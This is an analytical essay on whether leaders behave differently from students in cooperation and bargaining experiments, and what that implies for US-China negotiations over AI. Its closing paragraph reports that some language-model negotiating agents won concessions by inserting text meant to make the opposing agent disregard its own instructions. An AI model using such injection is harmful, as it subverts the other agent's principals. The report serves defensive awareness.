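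The legislators seemed to respond more strongly when they received information that others at the table did not have. This information would not change what a selfish player does, because taking everything is best whether the fund triples or grows by half. But each point left in the fund returns 0.6 if the fund triples and 0.3 if it grows by half. Someone with the average aversion to being ahead that Dannenberg and colleagues measured among climate negotiators would contribute alongside others only if the return were above 0.41, so they would leave the points in the fund at 0.6 and take them at 0.3.

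The table shows how many more points players took than those in groups where everyone knew the fund would triple. Standard errors are in brackets.

| What the player knew | Legislators | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fund grows by half, and everyone knows | +19.6 (12.0) | +27.9 (16.5) |
| Fund grows by half, and only three players know, including this one | +39.4 (10.9) | +26.6 (16.6) |
| Fund grows by half, but this player doesn't know | +9.8 (15.5) | +15.7 (22.9) |
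| Fund triples, and only three players know, including this one | −4.8 (12.3) | +2.6 (13.7) |
| Fund triples, but this player doesn't know | +12.1 (15.8) | −18.8 (22.9) |

The estimate of 39.4 is the only significant one in the table. It suggests that legislators took more when they had bad news that others lacked, which would have let them benefit from whatever the uninformed players left in the fund.

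A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The gap between 39.4 and 26.6 is 12.8 points, with a standard error of about 20. When everyone knew the bad news, the students, if anything, reacted more. The estimates for legislators come from 74 decisions across six conditions, or about 12 in each.

### Experiments run on both leaders and the public

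Butler and Kousser's study included only 68 people and one type of game. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2022) pooled many experiments that researchers had run on both political leaders and another sample. The leaders included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The other samples were either members of the general public or people who were easy to recruit.

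*Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) describes Kertzer's method and reanalyses his data, which cover 162 treatment effects from 26 studies. Kertzer calculated how much each treatment changed the leaders' answers and the other sample's answers, then took the difference. In Butler and Kousser's experiment, for example, talk lowered the amount taken by 4 points among legislators and 15 among students, so the difference is 11. This calculation doesn't account for the two groups' different starting levels.

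The difference was statistically significant for 39 of the 162 treatments (24%). About eight would be significant by chance if leaders and the public always responded alike. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, 19 remained significant (12%). Kertzer concludes that the effects on leaders and the public don't differ significantly in size 88% of the time.

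Some differences between leaders and the public are in direction as well as size, and these can matter more. In a study by Steven Rosenzweig (2021), members of the public thought voters would reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought, if anything, that violence might help a candidate. Someone who used the public's answers to predict the politicians' answers would have got the direction wrong.

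Very little of this evidence concerns cooperation for real money. Judging by the studies that Guntermann and Lenz label in their charts, Butler and Kousser's appears to be the only cooperation game, and its players earned nothing for themselves. Leif Helland and colleagues had parliamentarians and students play a lobbying game, and the parliamentarians did worse than the students. Other studies tested, for instance, whether newspaper opinion pieces change people's minds.

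The pooled comparisons of leaders with the public mostly leave out experiments in which participants interact with one another, but researchers draw conclusions about leaders most often from these experiments. Butler and Kousser reviewed 51 laboratory experiments published in leading political science journals between 2002 and 2012, 37 of which used college students. Participants interacted in 22 of the 51, and half of those articles drew conclusions about leaders, compared with only three of the other 29.

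Hypothetical choices are another problem. Fitzgerald, an economist in Amsterdam, argues that experimenters should keep paying people based on at least some of their choices, because this helps treatment effects carry over outside the experiment. If he is right, two groups that respond alike to a hypothetical choice may respond differently when money is at stake.

### Treatments that changed nothing

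Two groups will seem to respond alike to a treatment that neither notices. Guntermann and Lenz suspected that this accounted for some of the similarity between leaders and the public. They removed 23 effects, such as placebos and outcomes that had nothing to do with politics, and then combined similar effects from the same study, which left 90. They then looked separately at the treatments that had clearly changed people's answers.

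| Effects included | Number | Leaders and the public differ significantly, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 12% |
| After exclusions and pooling | 90 | 23% |
| Treatment significantly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Treatment significantly affected leaders | 30 | 63% |

Where a treatment had no significant effect on either group, only 7% of the differences were significant. Guntermann and Lenz therefore accept that Kertzer's result holds up under their checks, but doubt it shows that leaders and the public respond alike.

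The 63% probably exaggerates the gap. In a small sample, an effect is more likely to reach significance if chance has made it look larger than it is, so choosing treatments with significant effects on leaders also picks out cases where chance has widened the gap between leaders and the public. Guntermann and Lenz say that 28 and 30 effects are too few for strong conclusions.

Small samples also make it easy to miss a real difference. Suppose a treatment raises support for a policy from about 50% to about 70% among the public, but only to about 55% among leaders. If researchers test it on 1,000 members of the public and 100 leaders, and treat half of each group, they will find a significant difference between the two effects about 30% of the time, even before correcting for the number of tests.

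### Who becomes a leader

Leaders and the public may also hold different views simply because leaders are a different mix of people. Kertzer tested this with surveys from 12 years between 1975 and 2018, in which 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public answered matching questions. For each year, he calculated the correlation between the two groups' answers before and after adjusting for demographics.

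| Correlation between leaders' and the public's answers | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.38 (2016) | 0.80 (1986) |
| Adjusted for demographic characteristics | 0.76 (1998) | 0.90 (1986) |

The adjustment made the two groups' answers much more closely correlated, so a good part of the disagreement seems to come from who the leaders are rather than from their experience of foreign policy. But the correlation shows only that the answers rise and fall together from question to question, not that their levels match. If leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

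These surveys also measured attitudes rather than decisions. Guntermann and Lenz came closer to decisions by comparing leaders with the public in the untreated groups of the paired experiments, which covered more than foreign policy. The correlation between leaders and the public was 0.87 without demographic adjustment.

Butler and Kousser's results suggest that demographic composition could matter in games too. Married legislators took 32 fewer points per game than unmarried ones, after controlling for age, party and other characteristics, and Republicans took about 20 more than Democrats. The marriage gap is more than three times the gap between legislators and students. Few undergraduates are married, so some of the difference between legislators and students may not come from holding office. But the estimates come from only 37 people, and those who marry may have been more cooperative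 before they married.

Members of the minority party took about 12 more points than others, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. (The article's introduction states the reverse.) One legislator predicted this result after the game. Butler and Kousser suggest that time in the minority may teach legislators that they have little in common with their colleagues, or that a different type of person may run for office when they expect to be in the minority.

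### Selection, experience and the size of the gap

Researchers who expect leaders to behave differently usually argue that voters and parties select unusual people and that office then changes them. This can explain why the leaders in the American ultimatum experiment demanded more than students did, and why those with longer careers demanded the most. It doesn't as easily explain why leaders and the public responded similarly to most of the treatments in Kertzer's analysis, unless many of those treatments had no effect.

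Researchers who think the gap between leaders and the public is overstated can explain that similarity, and why attitudes converge after adjusting for demographics. They can also attribute some of the striking differences in single studies to small samples. They are less able to explain why differences were more common among treatments that clearly worked.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a difference. If parties and voters choose older and more educated people, leaders will differ from student subjects whether or not holding office changes anyone. That gap matters for predicting what leaders will do, even if it disappears after demographic adjustment. The adjustment helps researchers decide whom to study next. If demographic characteristics produce the gap, they can recruit ordinary citizens who resemble leaders, which Butler and Kousser suggest as a next step, but if office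 produces it, they need to study leaders themselves.

The two sides also tend to measure different things. The ultimatum experiment with American leaders compared levels, whereas Kertzer's main analysis compared effects, so their results don't contradict each other.

The best evidence on whether holding office changes people is a 2013 study by Daniel Enemark, Clark Gibson and colleagues, which Butler and Kousser describe. It compared candidates who had narrowly won an election with candidates who had narrowly lost. The two groups should be much alike, so selection can't easily explain a difference between them. The winners showed more reciprocity in a trust game, which suggests that holding office can make people more cooperative. The study doesn't show how large this effect is compared with the other differences between politicians and students.

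### Later comparisons

Later work has found both similarities and differences between politicians and the public. Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas, Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This supports the view that the gap between leaders and the public is overstated, though choosing whether to take advantage of domestic rivals differs from contributing to a common fund.

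Leaders may also misjudge the public. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) pooled seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy leaders, 13,687 members of the American public and 24 questions. The leaders thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a further experiment, they also underestimated how much the public responds to signals from international organisations. In the version published in 2026, Kertzer and colleagues attributed these errors mainly to stereotypes about the public, not to leaders assuming that others think as they do.

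Misreading the public could matter even if leaders and the public respond alike when they decide for themselves. The Korean delegates could read what their teammates wanted, but a politician often has to guess what voters want. A politician who wrongly thinks voters oppose an agreement may hold back on their behalf.

Comparisons of students with other professionals give no simple rule for correcting student results. Finocchiaro Castro, Guccio and Romeo (2025), in *Assessing risk attitudes among physicians, medical students, and non-medical students*, compared 159 physicians with 274 students and found the physicians more willing to risk money. Grüner ran paid experiments with farmers and agricultural students. The students were less impatient than the farmers and less inclined to retaliate against unfair treatment, but the results on altruism were mixed, whereas earlier studies had found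 students less generous. Neither study included people who negotiate for others.

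## What carries over to delegations bargaining over AI

The United States and China now bargain over AI through economic officials who answer to their presidents, with company executives close by. Few participants in the experiments held comparable positions, and a deal on AI differs in several ways from the games they played.

### Who bargains

The US and China agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Under President Donald Trump, different officials took over the talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as a round of trade consultations that also covered AI. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue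 held within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also dealt with tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House later that month and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. On 10 November Bessent said a summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

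The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the meeting included this agreement. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general and says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. There seem to be no public reports of a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

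On 29 September Trump also signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with six company executives. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of the board in charge. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD came to the meeting but didn't sign.

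In this case, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed for government rules while Trump preferred light regulation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. So the companies were not simply trying to give up as little as possible. A company may want a rule that also binds its competitors, even if it wouldn't slow down alone.

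Executives also travel with the state delegations. Huang was not on the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the May summit in Beijing, as Fudan University notes, but he was there and at the September summit in Washington. He resigned in November, and Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The two governments dispute the sale of Nvidia's chips to China.

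The climate studies sampled hardly any executives, since they recruited mainly from ministries, delegations and scientific bodies. The closest group is the 27 company strategists who played the American ultimatum game, but the main results combine them with officials. Executives could bargain differently from climate delegates because they answer to a board and investors, and the other signatories are their direct competitors.

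Bessent and He also differ from elected representatives. Each answers to a superior who can dismiss him at any time, whereas teammates could replace the student representatives only between games, if at all. The findings about electoral pressure may therefore apply better to Trump than to the officials who negotiate.

### Five differences from the collective-risk game

The table compares the collective-risk game with an agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

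| | Collective-risk game | Agreement to limit frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All players know the target | Nobody knows where the danger begins, and the parties need a common definition of frontier AI |
| Gain from holding back | The money kept, whatever the others do | A lead over the other side, which is larger if the other side slows down |
| Decisive parties | Usually four or six, who can cover for one another | Two governments and a few companies |
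| Observing contributions | Usually everyone sees each contribution | Much of the activity is hard to see |
| Consent at home | A delegate's choice binds the team at once | A deal may need approval after the delegates have signed |

An uncertain threshold reduced cooperation among students largely because of the payoffs, so the direction of the effect may well carry over to other people who care about their own side's gains.

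Bargaining over AI adds a dispute over definitions. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A limit defined by the computing power used to train a model also becomes outdated quickly, because developers learn to get more out of the same chips, which would be like the target in the game rising between rounds.

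In the collective-risk game, a student who holds back €2 keeps €2 however much the others contribute. The incentives are different in a race, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models mathematically. In each round, two development teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, and the teams share the market in proportion to their speed. If ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, a team that does so alone gets 60% of the market in that round instead of half. If both ignore them, each still gets half, but the danger is greater than if both had followed them.

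Observation is a problem because neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Even then, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a commander had weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without doing so. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

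Computing power is easier to count, but an inspector could still miss some of it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reports. On those figures, an inspector who counted only domestic and legally imported chips inside China would miss almost 40% of the total. New American restrictions target both routes.

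Poor observation hinders generous and selfish players alike. An extortioner can't give a fixed fraction of what the others give without knowing the amount, and a side that wants to reward restraint has to be able to see it. False alarms can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If there is a 20% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the chance of five years without such a mistake is about 33%.

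In the experiments, nobody could overturn a delegate's contribution once it was made, but a formal US treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. American politicians are far apart on AI. Trump has rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. An unwritten understanding between presidents avoids the Senate vote but binds the next president less.

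Pressure from home can favour more cooperation or less. Washington announced new chip restrictions in November, after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections and American critics of China had gained momentum. That resembles the Korean delegates, who leaned towards the teammate who wanted to give less. But Xi has a party congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to keep relations stable, according to The Straits Times. In the newspaper's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, saw a domestic benefit for Trump in a farm-trade deal with China. What carries over from the experiments may depend on who influences the delegation.

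### Two equal sides

With two decisive parties, nobody else can make up a shortfall. The extortion condition derived for the climate game shows how much difference this makes. The numbers that follow come from a calculation with invented figures, not from an experiment.

Suppose two equal sides each have 100 units, which stand for what they could gain by pressing ahead with AI. They avert a disaster if together they give up 100. If they split this equally, each gives up 50. If they miss the target, then with probability *p* each loses everything it has left.

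Now let side A give only half as much as side B. For the two to reach 100, B must give 66.7 and A gives 33.3, so B pays two thirds of its endowment and keeps 33.3 for certain. If B refuses, A gives nothing either, and B's 100 units are worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average. Paying is worthwhile for B only if

33.3 ≥ 100 × (1 − *p*)

which means that B must believe the risk of disaster is at least two thirds. In the six-player climate game, the same extortioner could succeed at a risk of about 55%, because five people shared the cost of the gap.

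The last column of the next table assumes a risk of 90% and shows B's share of what the two sides gain compared with both giving nothing.

| A gives this fraction of what B gives | B pays | A pays | Lowest risk at which B should pay | B's share of the joint gain at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 57% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 67% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 13% |
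| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | None: B would be better off refusing |

Unlike in the six-player game, a side that pays nothing can't succeed here at a 90% risk.

The American leaders' tendency to reject low offers would limit A further. If people treated this deal like an ultimatum offer, the average student would accept 29% of the gain, while the average leader would just refuse. To satisfy that leader, A would have to pay about 53% as much as B, compared with 27% in the six-player game. But a refusal is more dangerous with two parties, since no third country can step in.

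### The more worried side pays more

The table's second and fourth columns contain the same numbers. With a target of this size, the most a side should pay, as a percentage of its endowment, is the probability it puts on disaster. The two sides may disagree about that probability. If one believes the risk is 90% and the other 30%, they would give at most 90 and 30, which is enough to reach the target of 100, but the more worried side must pay at least 70, more than twice as much as the other. If they believe 60% and 30%, they would give at most 90 between them, so no deal can work, however well the delegates negotiate.

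A government therefore gains by seeming less worried than it is. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good", although he added that it needed watching, and Xi spoke of preventing security risks. Both may have been sincere, and neither gave a probability. If AI negotiators are as loyal to their country's position as the climate negotiators in Paris may have been, scientists' reports might change their private views without changing their offers.

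But exaggeration can prevent a deal that would have left both sides better off, for example when the side that believes 60% meets one that believes 50% but claims 30%.

Tying AI to trade can help the two sides close such a gap. If their estimates are 50% and 30%, they would together give at most 80 of the 100 needed. Suppose the more worried side offers a tariff concession, conditional on meeting the target, that costs it 10 and is worth 30 to the other side. The most it would give towards the target falls from 50 to 40, but the other side's limit rises from 30 to 60, so together they can just reach 100. The collective-risk game has no such concessions, so it may make agreement look harder than it is for Bessent and He, who have tariffs, farm purchases and minerals on the same agenda.

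The same link can also spread a dispute from one subject to another. China's commerce ministry said the American chip restrictions of November violated what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures. Days later it still extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals.

### If restraint does not add up

In all these calculations, extra restraint by B makes up for what A fails to do. That fits a danger that grows with a worldwide total, such as the computing power in use, but fits badly if one developer acting alone can build a system that escapes control, because B's restraint then doesn't offset A's recklessness.

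Suppose each side earns 100 by going ahead and 50 by holding back, but if either goes ahead, there is a 90% chance that both lose everything. The table shows B's average earnings.

| | A holds back | A goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 50 | 5 |
| B goes ahead | 10 | 10 |

B should do whatever A does, whether that is holding back or going ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to cooperate but needs to be sure that the other will too. B should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that A will. At a risk of 60%, though, going ahead is worth 40 and holding back alone is worth 20, so B needs to be at least 67% sure that A will hold back. A's strategy of giving half as much doesn't help here, because half measures by A save nobody.

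The private gain from a lead can turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma. If going ahead alone is worth 150 instead of 100, it yields only 15 on average at a 90% risk, so B still holds back if A does. At a 60% risk it yields 60, more than the 50 from mutual restraint, so B goes ahead even if it is certain that A won't. Yet both would be better off if both held back than if both went ahead.

Whether students' behaviour in the collective-risk game is a useful guide depends partly on how far one side can make up for another's shortfall, a technical question that no behavioural experiment can answer. If one side can't, the repeated prisoner's dilemmas and the studies of trust between teams may be better models. But the pairs of students who cooperated well in such games could see what their opponents had done.

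### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies the race itself. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it also built up a risk for the player who chose it. Only the maximum risk differed between versions of the game, at 10%, 60% or 90%.

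The researchers conclude that players' attitudes to risk don't fully explain unsafe development. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also contributed. They therefore argue that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, not only address the individual developer's risk.

The conclusion fits the finding that many students give more when others do, and supports the idea that an agreement should give each side evidence of the other's pace. However, the competitive structure was the same in every version. The experiment can therefore show that players reacted to their opponents, but not how much safer they would have been with less competition, so the policy advice goes a step beyond what was tested.

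The risk in this experiment also fell only on the player who took it. That is a good model of a developer who may lose money or reputation alone when its unsafe system fails, but not of a disaster that strikes both sides, where a cautious player suffers for the other's choice. If the risk were shared, someone who dislikes being exploited might react more strongly to an unsafe opponent, or might give up on caution sooner.

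No published experiment seems to have had officials or executives bargain over an AI treaty with real money at stake. Evidence about such people comes from exercises with imagined stakes.

### Officials and experts in AI exercises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled design. In it, 214 national-security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the teams' responses to the same crisis. The human and simulated teams chose broadly similar actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and results varied between models. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

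That last result is a reason for caution about replacing scarce officials with simulated ones. A simulation that ignores the players' characters can't show how professionals differ from other people. The wargame also tested how teams handle a military crisis, not what they would give up for a limit on AI, and it had no student teams for comparison.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act for governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. They report that races tended to be destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity also mattered a good deal. The collective-risk game leaves it out,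 since players cannot steal each other's contributions.

These are observations by the people who ran the games. The players and events differed from game to game, so a reader can't tell whether an agreement failed because of its terms, the personalities at the table or a crisis the facilitators introduced. No player lost money when an agreement collapsed. RAND, an American research organisation, has also run exercises in which policymakers respond to imagined AI crises. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions from them about how a real government would behave.

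The exercises are still useful for finding moves that an experimenter would not have thought to allow. They could also become experiments if the organisers kept the script fixed and randomly varied one rule between games, such as whether the teams can inspect each other's laboratories. Even with 43 games, split evenly between the two rules, a comparison would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time if agreements held in 40% of games without inspections and 70% of games with them.

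### Delegates made of software

Some experiments replace the human delegate with a computer program. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025) recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four. Each player had 40 tokens worth £4, and the group had to contribute 80 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% risk of losing what was left. As in the 2008 game at that risk, players could expect to keep 20 tokens whether everyone contributed the fair share of 20 or nobody contributed anything.

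Some players chose a contribution in every round, while the others programmed an agent once and then had to watch. These players set the agent's first contribution, its response to the average the other three had given in the previous round, and an amount in the common account at which it would switch to a second set of responses. Players in some groups could give only 0, 2 or 4 tokens a round, and those in other groups could give any whole number from 0 to 4. After the game, all groups learned they would play a second game, and players with agents could reprogram them.

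| | Players who decided each round | Players who programmed an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 44 | 71 |
| Met the target in game 1 | 37 (84%) | 42 (59%) |
| Success with five possible amounts, both games | 91% | About 50% |
| More unequal contributions within groups | No | Yes |

People did not use the agents to free-ride. With three possible amounts, groups with agents collected significantly more than groups without them in both games (p = 0.006 and p = 0.024), averaging 91.8 tokens in game 1 and 79.9 in game 2. But many groups were above or below 80, and groups with agents were no more successful than those without. With five possible amounts, they were significantly less successful (p = 0.001 in both games).

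Agents that match the others' average from the previous round can narrowly miss the target. Suppose four such agents choose among three possible amounts, and three start with 2 tokens while one starts with 0. In round 2, the three match an average of 1.33, which the program rounds to 2, and the fourth matches an average of 2. All four therefore give 2 in that round and every later one. The group ends with 78 tokens, 2 short of the target, which a human player would have added in round ten. A player who gave 20 tokens can then expect to keep 10, half of what they would expect if nobody had given anything.

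Terrucha and colleagues stress that in groups with agents, players who had failed gave more in game 2, and their groups did as well as those that had succeeded. Without agents, groups that had failed collected less in game 2 than groups that had succeeded (p = 0.03). The researchers think that programming an agent in advance keeps people calm, or that people see an agent's low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal. They conclude that delegation seems fundamental to sustaining cooperation in the long term.

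That conclusion rests on only two games. Only seven of the groups without agents failed the first game, so there is little evidence that such groups give up after a failure. When players had five amounts to choose from, the groups without agents succeeded 91% of the time in both games, so few had a failure to recover from. An earlier experiment found software delegates more helpful, but it used groups of six and a 90% risk. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that these two differences, along with the number of possible amounts, may explain the contrast. The effect of this one rule therefore seems to depend on details of the game, even without a change in the subject pool.

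A software delegate acts only for the person who programmed it, unlike the representatives in the German and Korean experiments. It is more like a delegate with strict instructions from the capital, who can respond to the other side only in ways that ministers foresaw. The near misses suggest that a treaty with fixed commitments should allow a late correction, such as a review before the deadline. Seeing the instructions may also help. Between the two games, players could look at how the others had programmed their agents. Terrucha and colleagues suggest testing whether this makes people more forgiving, because most agents that gave little had instructions to give more if the others did.

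*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports a competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share for themselves, much as research on human negotiators would predict. Some agents also won concessions by inserting text designed to make the other side's program disregard its own instructions, a tactic with no close human equivalent. A foreign ministry that used an AI agent to bargain would have to guard against this kind of attack.
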